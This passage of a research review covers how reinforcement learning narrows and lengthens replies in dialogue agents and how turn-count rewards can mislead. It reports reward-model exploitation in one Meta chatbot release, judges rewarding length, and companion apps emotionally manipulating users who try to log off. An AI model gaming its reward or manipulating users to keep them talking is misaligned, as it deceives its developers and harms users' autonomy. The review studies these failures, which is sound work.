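Adding this term to the earlier formula raises the old probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, so the proportions change even when all replies are equally good. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.05, the exponent is 3, and the generic reply from the example goes from 30% to 79% although it is no better than the others.

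Likelier answers might also be clearer or better organised, and so more helpful even when they are no more correct. Some of the measured bias may therefore be good judgement. More data wouldn't necessarily remove the rest. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model that perfectly reproduces people's preferences also reproduces their preference for likelier answers. A model acting as judge in SOTOPIA may have learned this preference from its own training on human ratings, but the test with human raters doesn't show that it has.

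Researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and later preference training reduced it. After preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in one test set got answers that all meant the same thing. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites other work in which some families of models lost the most variety during supervised fine-tuning. The paper also finds that collapse isn't inevitable, since some models' outputs vary more than the human text they should resemble.

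*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* mentions that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the model's fine-tuning data. A dialogue agent's stock phrases could also come from a specific set of fine-tuning examples.

Changing how replies are sampled from a collapsed model may not help much. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked models to choose among options that should have been equally likely, and more than 94% of the calls returned the same option. Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, couldn't correct the worst cases, where the preferred option was more than a million times more likely than its rival.

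*Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several replies along with their probabilities, which gives the program more replies to choose from without changing the policy. In one test, a model played a person being asked to donate to a children's charity. At each turn it listed several replies and the program drew one at random, in some runs according to the stated probabilities. The replies became more varied, with fewer empty ones such as repeated goodbyes at the end, and donation amounts came closer to those of real people. The model's language was still more complicated than real people's.

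Most of the benefit might come from asking for several replies at once, with or without probabilities. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, jokes requested one at a time averaged 1.83, jokes from a list 2.93, and jokes from a list with probabilities 3.01. The gap between the two kinds of list was larger for poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for a list with probabilities worked about as well as asking for all possible answers, or slightly worse.

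### How each round of training narrows the next

The formula gives the end point of training, but the agent reaches it by sampling replies, and this sampling can also narrow its choices. Each new batch contains more of the kind of reply that scored above average in the last round and fewer of the others.

The agent produces a reply with a 30% probability three times as often as one with a 10% probability. If both earn the same above-average reward, the first gets about three times as much reinforcement, so its lead grows. Once a reply's probability has fallen to 1%, it has an 85% chance of not appearing in a group of 16 samples, and the agent can't learn that a reply works if it never tries it. As *PRISM* (2026) explains, the reward then comes from repeated variants of the same solution, and improvement stalls.

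Entropy falls throughout this process, which is sometimes desirable. An agent learning to multiply, for example, should become more certain of the answer. In a conversation, many replies may be equally good, so falling entropy could mean either that the agent has learned what works or that it has stopped trying other replies.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as merely a counterweight that developers have to tune carefully. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so common outcomes lose their advantage. The policy then gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. In the example, the generic reply would fall from 30% to 14% and each specific reply would rise to about 12%.

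This method would be harder to apply to dialogue than to problems with a short final answer. Two offers to work Daniel's Friday shift can differ in every word, so the developer would need to decide which replies count as the same outcome. Poor replies would also get a share of the probability. A reply that scores 0.35 would be half as likely as one that scores 0.7, however many better replies there were.

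A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, suggests limiting how long training keeps reinforcing a reply. Standard training compares a reply's score with the average for that context. The generic reply scores 0.8 against an average of 0.73, so training reinforces it until it has replaced nearly all other replies and the average has risen to 0.8. The post proposes comparing each reply's score with the agent's prediction for that reply. Once the agent correctly predicts 0.8, the reply gets no further reinforcement. The post works this out for a case with two actions, which is much simpler than a language model.

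#### When the partner is a copy

In self-play, the agent trains by talking to a copy of itself, so any loss of variety affects both sides of the conversation. If the same narrowing policy plays Daniel, he might just say "Sorry, I can't" without mentioning the recital. Maya then has nothing specific to respond to, so a generic reply is again her best choice. The agent trains on these conversations in the next round.

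A similar problem occurs when developers train models on text written by earlier versions. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes theoretical results in which variety shrinks towards zero if synthetic text replaces all the original data in each generation. If developers add the synthetic text to the original data instead, the model can remain stable.

The comparison with self-play is loose, because a reward can favour good replies whereas simple copying doesn't, and the scenarios that people wrote stay the same from round to round. Still, it suggests that a developer could keep some human dialogues in the training data or have the agent talk to a variety of partners. An agent can also improve through self-play, as the model that Jiang and colleagues trained did, at least by GPT-5's ratings.

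### The Echo Trap

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of this kind of collapse, in small language models trained on four tasks rather than on social conversation. In one task, the agent chose between two slot-machine arms with names such as Dragon and Phoenix. The others were Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), Frozen Lake (crossing slippery ice without falling into a hole) and WebShop (finding a product that matches a request). Episodes lasted at most five turns, and the agent wrote out its reasoning before each action.

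With standard training, the agents improved at first on the slot machines and Sokoban, then collapsed. Early in training, one agent speculated about what dragons and phoenixes symbolise and which arm might pay better. By step 150 it was writing near-copies of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" without giving a reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap, in which the agent keeps reusing wording that once came with a reward. Dragon was in fact the better arm, so for a while the agent could stop reasoning without earning less reward.

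The reasoning also got shorter, from 66 tokens to under 18 on the slot machines and from 307 to 90 in Sokoban. The agent wrote this text for itself, so the drop doesn't show that what it says to a partner would shrink in the same way.

The slot machines resemble the choice between a safe reply and a specific one. One arm always paid 0.15, while the other paid 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.25. An agent that tries the second arm four times has a 32% chance of winning nothing and concluding that the first arm is better. A dialogue agent could likewise come to prefer safe replies even if specific ones were better on average.

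Wang, Wang and colleagues looked for early signs of collapse. The most useful was the spread of rewards among several attempts at the same task, which shrinks when the attempts become alike. On Frozen Lake, with the PPO algorithm, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, while average reward didn't collapse until step 90. On the slot machines, the spread was lowest around step 70, before reward peaked at step 120. In Sokoban, the spread and average reward fell together near step 10, so there was no warning. Entropy normally declined steadily, but sudden jumps in it often accompanied collapse. Spikes in the size of the training updates usually came when the agent was already unlikely to recover.

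#### Training on the tasks where results differ

Their remedy, StarPO-S, mainly filters the training data. At each step, the agent attempts every task several times, and StarPO-S keeps only the tasks whose rewards vary most. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the tasks extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented collapse. The researchers chose 25% as their default but warned that it may be too strict in other settings. Filtering helped GRPO less, and GRPO remained less stable than PPO.

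Such a filter could help because GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four replies score 0.79, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.81, the last gets the same credit as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. If the judge's ratings fluctuate slightly, the agent would be learning from noise. Dropping groups with little spread removes many of these cases.

StarPO-S also removed the KL penalty and let the probability of successful actions rise faster than that of unsuccessful ones could fall. Both changes delayed collapse. This is consistent with the finding that a strong penalty can also delay it, because the standard version's coefficient was only 0.001, too small to have constrained the policy much. The standard version also collapsed despite having an entropy bonus of the same size.

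The full method, StarPO-S, delayed collapse and improved final results, although it made little difference on WebShop, where rewards already varied widely. Stable training still didn't produce a strong agent. StarPO-S solved about 20% of the Sokoban puzzles, while a model that had imitated 1,000 solutions from a search program solved about 75%. The two were nearly equal on Frozen Lake.

None of these tasks involves persuading or getting to know anyone, and the agent's best action doesn't depend on another person's feelings. The clearest examples of the Echo Trap come from a task with only one turn. These examples show that multi-turn training methods can produce templated text, so the same failure is plausible in social dialogue, but they don't show how often it happens there.

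The filter would also need care with a judge's ratings, because a wide spread of scores might mean that the agent's replies differ in quality, or only that the judge is inconsistent about that kind of conversation. Rating the same dialogues twice would help distinguish the two. If an agent already gives the same reply every time, its scores will barely differ, so the filter will discard the scenarios where the agent most needs to learn something new.

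Later work by many of the same researchers supports filtering but raises a doubt about entropy bonuses. In *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gui and colleagues find that when rewards for the same input barely differ, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus dominate training. The agent's reasoning can then depend less and less on the input even as its wording keeps varying, a failure they call template collapse. An entropy bonus could therefore give Maya more ways to say "I understand" without helping her get Saturday off.

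## What makes replies shorter or longer

A model that gives everyone the same reply can settle on a short one or a long one, and reinforcement learning doesn't consistently make replies shorter or longer. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports both effects in models that answer questions about audio. Ordinary GRPO training shortened responses to almost nothing. With the paper's own reward, which is based on written criteria, responses kept growing and became unstable unless a length penalty was added. The penalty kept their length roughly constant.

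The runs used different rewards, so the reward can determine whether replies get shorter or longer. Length also depends on how the training program averages over words and on the dialogues the agent imitated before reinforcement learning.

### How the loss treats long and short replies

At each step, the training program calculates a loss from a batch of replies and changes the model to lower it. Under GRPO, the loss depends on each reply's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes a reply's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

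The original version of GRPO also divides each reply's loss by the number of tokens in the reply. If the advantage is +1, each token gets a weight of 0.1 in a 10-token reply and 0.01 in a 100-token reply. The table compares this with dividing every reply's loss by the same number, here 100.

| Reply | Advantage | Weight per token, original GRPO | Weight per token, same divisor for all |
|---|---|---|---|
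| 10 tokens, above average | +1 | +0.1 | +0.01 |
| 100 tokens, above average | +1 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| 10 tokens, below average | −1 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| 100 tokens, below average | −1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Under the original version, training reinforces successes and punishes failures more strongly when they are short, so successes tend to get shorter and failures longer. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that training only on successes would favour short replies, and training only on failures would favour long ones. *RL in Name Only* (2025) tested part of this with a simpler method that has the same bias, and found that training on correct and incorrect answers together produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone.

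Average response length can rise or fall, depending on how often the model fails. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), responses tend to get longer on exceptionally difficult problems, where most rewards are negative, and shorter on problems the model sometimes solves. Under GRPO, though, a problem the model never solves can't make responses longer by itself, because equal rewards give every attempt an advantage of zero.

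This bias affects how researchers should interpret growing responses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, wrote longer answers as training went on, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the loss may explain some of the growth. They trained a small model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving.

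Their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by the reply's own length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, which gave extra weight to problems where the scores barely differed. With Dr. GRPO, responses still got longer as the reward rose, but they didn't keep growing as they had with GRPO, and wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter. The loss therefore explains some of the extra length but probably not all of it.

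Another correction divides by the total number of tokens in the group of replies. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, took this approach from a method called DAPO. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven other methods that don't divide by reply length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when replies keep getting longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

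Switching algorithms doesn't necessarily avoid the bias. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source programs for PPO, the algorithm used in some of the Echo Trap experiments. All five divided by reply length, although PPO's published formula doesn't.

Most dialogues have no correct answer, but GRPO treats any reply that scores below the group's average as a failure. Maya's "I understand. Thank you for letting me know!" is about ten tokens long, so each of its tokens gets ten times the weight of a token in a 100-token reply with the same score. Training therefore encourages each token ten times as strongly if the reply scores above average, and discourages it ten times as strongly if the reply scores below.

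Dividing by length therefore speeds up whatever the agent learns from the scores about short replies. This could hasten a collapse if short replies already score well, but it could also help the agent drop a bad one-liner sooner. Wang, Chong and colleagues still included this division in the formula they used to train their SOTOPIA agent in 2026.

### Scorers that prefer length, and penalties that restrain it

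An agent's replies will get longer if its scorer rates longer replies higher. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023), an early study of this, found that rewarding a model for length alone reproduced most of the improvement it got from a learned reward model. The implausibly long replies in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* also came from training on a judge's ratings.

A developer can correct a judge's scores for length. If the scores rise by 0.1 for every 50 extra words, even when people see no difference in quality, subtracting that amount lowers a 120-word reply's score by 0.2 relative to a 20-word reply's. The 0.1 is hard to estimate because some replies are longer for a good reason, as when a counter-offer takes more words than a refusal.

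Penalising length directly is simpler, but it can shorten replies too much if the target moves. *HAPO* (2025) trains models to reason concisely by comparing each response with the shortest length recorded so far for the same problem. Shorter responses set new records, which strengthened the incentive to write even shorter ones. The average length fell steadily and began to level off around the fourth pass through the training data. In a dialogue, a similar rule could make one "I understand" that happened to score well the standard for the length of every later reply.

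*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed length target for its SOTOPIA agents. The agents can write out some reasoning before they speak, and the partner sees only the spoken reply. In early experiments, the agents gave lengthy replies without any better strategy, so the researchers added a length penalty that applies only to the spoken part.

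They multiply the reward for progress towards the goal by a length factor:

length factor = (1 − c) / 2

where c is (spoken tokens − 250)/75, limited to the range from −1 to 1. The factor is 0.5 for a reply of 250 tokens and zero for anything from 325 tokens up. Replies of 175 tokens or fewer get full credit. Wang, Li and colleagues describe this as a penalty for departing from the target, but under the formula a five-token reply loses nothing.

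The reward for progress, which Wang, Chong and colleagues later borrowed, gave Maya's counter-offer 0.75 and a stock reply 0.5. If the counter-offer takes 250 tokens, the length factor reduces its reward to 0.375, so the stock reply "I understand" earns more. At 175 tokens, or roughly 130 words, the counter-offer keeps its full 0.75. The penalty therefore favours a stock reply only when the alternative is too long, and Maya can easily offer to work Daniel's Friday shift in 130 words.

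#### Hidden reasoning and spoken words

The agents choose among four modes of reasoning. In the simplest, they answer immediately. In the second, they first consider the partner's intentions and their own speaking style. In the third, they also review the conversation history and plan a strategy. In the fourth, they imagine how several strategies might turn out.

Ordinary GRPO doesn't compare the modes, and agents trained with it came to use the fourth mode almost exclusively. The researchers' method, AMPO (Adaptive Mode Policy Optimization), also compares the average reward of each mode. If every sampled reply earns the same reward, AMPO favours the mode that uses fewer tokens.

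The table gives results for agents based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model when they talked to copies of themselves. The token counts include both reasoning and speech.

| Training | Average tokens per turn | Goal score, all tasks | Goal score, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMPO | 647 | 8.95 | 7.85 |
| AMPO without the length penalty | 1,617 | 8.64 | 7.56 |
| GRPO | 905 | 8.87 | 7.44 |
| GRPO without the length penalty | 1,705 | 8.59 | 7.56 |
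| Simplest mode only | 101 | 8.55 | 7.08 |

The agent restricted to the simplest mode has no hidden reasoning, so almost all of its 101 tokens, or about 75 words, are speech. If the full AMPO agent spoke at a similar length, more than 80% of its output was hidden from its partner. An agent's total token count can therefore be a very poor measure of words per utterance.

Removing the length penalty increased AMPO's output by 970 tokens, more than doubling it, which Wang, Li and colleagues attribute to longer spoken replies. This figure may overstate the change in speech, because the reasoning in the last three modes includes a draft of the reply, so extra words could be counted twice. Still, the penalty applied only to speech, so the large effect of removing it suggests that the training judge gave longer replies higher scores, although it was supposed to score only progress towards the goal.

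Removing the length penalty made replies longer but didn't reliably improve goal scores. AMPO's scores fell, while GRPO's fell on the full set of tasks but rose slightly on the hard ones, from 7.44 to 7.56. A stricter penalty, with a target of 200 tokens, did no harm. Under it, AMPO used 566 tokens per turn and scored 8.00 on the hard tasks.

Cutting the reasoning as well can lower scores more. With O1-Pruner, a method designed to shorten reasoning, the Qwen agent used only 280 tokens per turn but scored just 6.91 on the hard tasks. An agent based on Llama 3.1 got down to 162 tokens with the same method and scored 7.49, close to the 7.59 it reached with GRPO at 865 tokens. How much an agent can shorten its output without losing skill evidently depends on the model.

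The AMPO agent also reasoned less as a conversation went on. It used the fourth mode in 53% of turns 1 to 4 and answered without reasoning in half of turns 14 to 20. Its total output per turn, including its reasoning, would therefore fall over the dialogue even if the replies its partner saw stayed the same length.

#### A penalty for repetition

Wang, Chong and colleagues instead penalized repetition, because they noticed that agents repeat material from their own earlier replies, which makes the conversation longer without adding information. Their program measures how many two-word sequences a reply shares with the agent's previous one and lowers the reward as the overlap grows, down to zero for an exact copy. On the hard tasks, removing this penalty lowered the average over all seven SOTOPIA dimensions from 3.69 to 3.53, while the goal score hardly changed.

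A rule against repetition that compares replies only within a single conversation would stop an agent from saying "See you later" five times in a row, but not from giving every partner the same templated reply.

### What the agent learned before, and where it practises

Behaviour cloning sets an agent's typical reply length before reinforcement learning starts. If the agent is cloned from GPT-4, which averaged 45.5 words per turn in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, its replies can get much shorter. A model trained on film subtitles starts with shorter replies, so they have more room to grow. The same reward could therefore shorten one agent's replies and lengthen another's.

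The length of the agent's replies before training also limits what it tries. If it almost never produces a reply under 40 words, training has few short replies to reinforce. Once short replies do appear, the KL penalty may do little to stop the agent from shifting toward them. Wang, Chong and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient at 0.001, which seems very weak given the earlier formula.

To separate the effect of the reward from that of the imitated dialogues, a developer could train one agent to imitate a wordy version of a set of dialogues and another to imitate a brief version, then train both with the same reward. If their replies converged on the same length, the reward would be what determines length, whereas a lasting difference would mean that the imitated dialogues had more influence.

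The situations in the reinforcement learning data also matter. Both SOTOPIA teams split their dialogues into single turns and trained the agent to respond to each one separately. They kept all the early turns where the agent hadn't yet reached its goal, but only two turns from the rest of each dialogue where it still hadn't and one where it had. The agents were therefore trained mostly on situations where there was still something to negotiate.

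Wang, Li and colleagues tested what happens when this variety is missing. They trained an AMPO agent only on situations from later in the dialogues. Its output fell from 647 tokens per turn to 139, and its goal score on the hard tasks fell from 7.85 to 7.12. The agent had probably lost most of its reasoning, since 139 tokens is close to the 101 used by the agent without hidden reasoning. Its spoken replies may have changed little, even though the drop in tokens looks like the collapse that developers worry about.

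### Dialogue agents whose replies changed length

*TRACER* (2026) describes two models, with 7 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to play the user in a conversation. For both, the average response got much shorter early in training and then stayed roughly the same length. Entropy fell smoothly at the same time, so the responses probably became less varied too. The paper describes the result as more concise, but a mild drift towards templates could produce the same changes in length and entropy.

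Growth in reply length is also well documented. The AMPO agents produced far more text without a length penalty, and the agents Yu and colleagues trained on SOTOPIA also became wordier.

Longer replies can still be templated. In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in scenes where a simulated user pressured the model to cross a boundary. In some of the dialogues they examined, the models gave long, polite, template-like replies that didn't address the user's concern. The users often stayed frustrated, and all 15 models had negative average scores, meaning that users typically ended up worse off than they started.

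A judge that reads a single reply might reward that kind of politeness, but a score based on the partner's reaction can penalize it. Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on such a score. After each reply, the simulated user updated one number for negative emotion and another for the relationship, and the reward depended on both the change after each reply and the final result. In scenes with a pushy user, the model's score rose from −21.4 to 0.2, on a scale where zero means no change and 100 means a realistic success. When the reward depended on the final result alone, the score reached only −16.0.

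Replies are most likely to get shorter when a brief reply scores about as well as a long one, especially if the loss divides by reply length. A wordy starting model, a strict length penalty, or training only on the later part of conversations also makes shortening more likely. Replies are most likely to get longer when the scorer rewards extra content and no penalty offsets that reward. Frequent failure can add to the growth when the loss divides by reply length, because each token in a long failed reply is then penalized less. Most SOTOPIA training rewards progress towards a goal, as judged by a language model, so without a length penalty, replies there seem more likely to get longer.

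## Turn count as a measure and as a reward

A developer who wants a booking system to be quick can penalize it for every turn. A chatbot that people talk to for company has no booking to complete, and *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (Cercas Curry, Hastie and Rieser, 2017) points out that it has no clear measure of success. Many developers of such chatbots measure how long people keep talking. Bored users can leave, so those who stay are probably getting something out of the conversation.

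A dull reply also gives the partner nothing to answer. If Daniel mentions his daughter's recital and the agent says "I understand", he has to think of a new topic or end the conversation. If the agent asks "When does it end?", he can simply answer. But people can also stop talking because their bus has arrived, or continue because they still haven't got what they came for.

### Counting turns until the talk goes dull

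In 2016, Li and colleagues used dialogue length to test whether reinforcement learning could fix the "See you later" problem. They started with a network trained on about 80 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and adjusted it with the mutual-information correction for generic replies. Two copies of the network then took turns replying, starting from a subtitle line, and each saw only the last two turns. Training dialogues lasted two turns at first and five at most.

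After every reply, the program calculated a reward with three parts, none of which counts turns.

The part for ease of answering is high when a reply is unlikely to draw a dull response. Li and colleagues listed eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea", and used the original subtitle network to estimate how likely each one was to come next. For a reply a, the reward is

r₁ = −(average, over the eight dull responses s, of log p(s|a) / length of s)

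If every word of those responses has a probability of 0.3 after "See you later" and 0.05 after "Why are you asking?", then r₁ is 1.2 for "See you later" and 3.0 for the question.

The part for new information is high when a speaker moves on from its own last line. The network represents each line as a list of numbers, h, and the program compares the speaker's previous line with its new one:

r₂ = −log cos(h(previous), h(new))

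The cosine is 1 for identical lines, so an exact repeat earns zero. A cosine of 0.5 earns 0.69.

The part for coherence stops the agent from earning the other two with nonsense. It combines how likely the reply is after the last two turns with how likely the partner's last line, q, is given the reply:

r₃ = log p(a|last two turns) / length of a + log p(q|a) / length of q

The second term counts against templated replies, because nobody can guess from "I don't know" what the partner had just said.

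Each reply's total reward is 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃. Training raises the sum of these totals over the simulated dialogue, so a reply also gets credit for the later rewards it leads to.

Li and colleagues then compared three models on 1,000 opening lines, with two copies of each model talking to each other. A dialogue ended when either speaker gave a dull response, identified from a list of eight phrases, or when two consecutive lines from the same speaker shared more than 80% of their words. To limit circular dialogues, they stopped every dialogue before it reached eight turns. They measured variety by counting distinct words and distinct two-word sequences per word of output.

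| Model | Average turns | Distinct words | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subtitle network | 2.68 | 0.0062 | 0.015 |
| Mutual information | 3.40 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.48 | 0.017 | 0.041 |

Reinforcement learning added about one turn to the dialogues of the mutual-information model. The replies also became more varied, so the agent was not just repeating one stock phrase that never triggers the rule.

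Neither speaker in these simulations could leave, so a plain count of turns would have given all three models the same figure, the turn cap. Li and colleagues instead stopped counting when the talk became dull, so their measure combines length with a crude test for templated replies. In the "See you later" dialogue, the count would stop at the fifth turn, when one speaker repeats itself.

The rule for ending dialogues misses some loops. In one simulated dialogue, the speakers kept asking each other's name and age and answering "Daniel" and "Twelve". Neither speaker said the same thing twice in a row, so the reward for new information didn't prevent the loop, and the rule wouldn't have detected it. The rule would also miss any dull phrase that isn't on its list. And because the agent was trained to avoid prompting similar dull responses, the increase in turns partly just shows that it learned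 its reward.

Human judges provide more independent evidence. Three judges compared each pair of outputs from the reinforcement-learning agent and the mutual-information model. For single replies, they preferred the agent's 40% of the time and the other model's 36%. They found the agent's replies easier to answer in 52% of cases and harder in 23%. When they read whole dialogues, they preferred the agent's 72% of the time and the other model's 12%. All of those dialogues had five turns, so the judges weren't favouring the one with more turns.

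The agent learned to end many replies with a question, such as "I'm 16, why are you asking?" The question seems to make little difference to the quality of a single reply, but it gives the partner something to say. The agent also sometimes switched to a less relevant subject, which Li and colleagues describe as a drawback of avoiding repetition.

They conceded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a good conversation, and said the reward would ideally come from people. Cercas Curry and colleagues similarly criticize rewards for whole dialogues, which they argue are mostly hand-crafted and lack grounding in what people perceive. One reward they discuss combined total length with the number of consecutive turns on the same topic and the number of different words the speakers used.

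### Chatbots with real users

Microsoft released the chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that it had attracted more than 660 million users and averaged 23 conversation-turns per session. They say this is more than the average for other chatbots or even human conversations. Their sample dialogues number a user's message and its reply as one turn, so the average is probably about 46 turns as SOTOPIA counts them.

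XiaoIce's developers used conversation-turns per session as their main measure of success. It was also the reward in their mathematical description of XiaoIce, although in practice they built the chatbot by trial and error. They knew that the number was easy to inflate. A bland reply like "I don't understand, what do you mean?" asks for an answer, so it can lengthen the current conversation, but few people want to come back to a chatbot that keeps saying it. Skills such as booking tickets can shorten the conversation while making the chatbot more useful.

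For this reason, the XiaoIce team averaged the count over millions of users and periods of one to six months. They also tracked the number of active users, which matters because people who leave for good drop out of the average. Suppose 60 users chat for 10 turns a day and 40 users chat for 40 turns, for an average of 22. If the chatbot annoys the 60 so much that they never return, the average rises to 40.

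Even among people who stay, more turns don't always mean a better conversation. Venkatesh and colleagues found that longer conversations got higher ratings across all the chatbots in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for social chatbots. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) later analysed one chatbot from the competition and found that users' ratings rose with the number of turns up to a point and then fell. The paper suggests that its own chatbot had limited content, so users who stayed long enough ran out of new things to hear. If so, turn count was a reasonable guide to quality except in very long conversations, which a reward for length would encourage.

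### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Such a reward could mislead an agent. Suppose Maya's agent earns its goal score plus 0.25 for every turn of the dialogue. If it settles the swap with Daniel in 8 turns and scores 9, its total is 11. If it drags the conversation out to 20 turns, irritating Daniel and scoring only 7, its total is 12.

Chai Research tested a reward for continued conversation on users of its app, where people chat with invented characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) defined mean conversation length as the average number of messages a user sends per session. They trained a reward model to predict whether the user would keep talking after a given reply. They took the labels from the app's logs, counting the last reply or last few replies in a conversation as unengaging and all earlier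 ones as engaging.

Irvine and colleagues' chatbot wrote four candidate replies at each turn, and the app sent the one that a reward model scored highest. The chatbot never changes, so this isn't reinforcement learning, but they describe it as a first step towards training on the same scores. With a reward model trained on 12 million examples, conversations were 51% longer than with the same chatbot alone.

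They also tried one reward model that predicted whether the user would press the button for a different reply, and another that predicted both events together. In a 30-day test, each version had its own group of new users. The table shows each version's change relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| Aim of the reward model | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
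| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Aiming for longer conversations brought more people back, so turn count has some value. But the version that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding bad replies improved retention about twice as much while hardly changing the length. The retention figures have a margin of error of about ±4.5 percentage points, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

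A possible explanation is that people answer replies they dislike. If a character says something confusing, the user may ask what it meant, which counts as engagement. The user may also press the button for a new reply, and only the second reward model would count that as a failure.

Users' own ratings show the same pattern. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get the full four stars raised conversation length by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error. Models that predicted whether a reply would get at least two or at least three stars raised it by 9% to 10%.

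Conversation length also depends on more than what the chatbot writes. When Irvine and colleagues delayed every reply by one second, conversations got 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. A faster server could therefore lengthen conversations without making the replies more interesting.

The paper's results call for some caution because it still has placeholders for a few of them. Its abstract also reports a largest gain in length of 70%, but the largest in the experiments it describes is 54%.

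If a user says good night and the chatbot says good night back, the conversation ends and the chatbot's reply is labelled unengaging. "Wait, I have a secret to tell you" would probably get an answer, so it would be labelled engaging. Predicting "love" reactions had the opposite effect in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, where the chat model learned to say goodbye. A small difference in which user behaviour the developer predicts could push a chatbot towards ending conversations or prolonging them.

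#### Meta's version

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of data more cautiously. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven-day tests on randomly chosen users compared each public version with the previous one. They measured breadth, the average share of periods in which a user was active, and depth, the amount of engagement per active user. The paper doesn't define the unit of depth, so it may not be a count of turns. A model that drove away casual users could raise depth, as in the example with 100 users, but its breadth would fall.

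Nie and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes. They used its predictions to help choose examples for supervised training, but not as the reward for reinforcement learning. That reward came from a model of paid annotators' preferences, because real users' behaviour was too noisy. To keep the preference model from learning superficial patterns, they filtered out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis.

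Seven of the eight versions released to the public improved both measures, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception was version 12. The reward model rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, far more than usual, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. When version 12 went live, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed.

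Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. They now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. Optimizing too hard for predicted engagement made the chatbot less engaging, but version 12 would have looked like the best so far if judged only by its reward.

The annotators at Meta also marked every reply that repeated a pattern from other replies or conversations. Nie and colleagues made this a regular check because templated replies were one of the two failures they saw most often. They don't say which stage of training caused the templated replies, but a chatbot can evidently have this problem while its developers are trying to keep people talking.

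### What companion apps say to a goodbye

A user's goodbye is a clear sign that the conversation should end, but a turn count treats any later turns as more engagement. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the program sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two coders classified the app's response. The researchers repeated this test 200 times for each app.

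The coders found emotional manipulation in 59% of responses from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none from Flourish, an app for mental wellness. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the figure to 31%. About a third of the manipulative responses suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the character, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13% of the manipulative responses, the character acted as if the user couldn't leave without permission.

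De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these responses work by having 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative responses based on the audit. People could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate survey, 1,137 other adults read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

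| Response to the goodbye | Further messages | Further words | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 | 43 |
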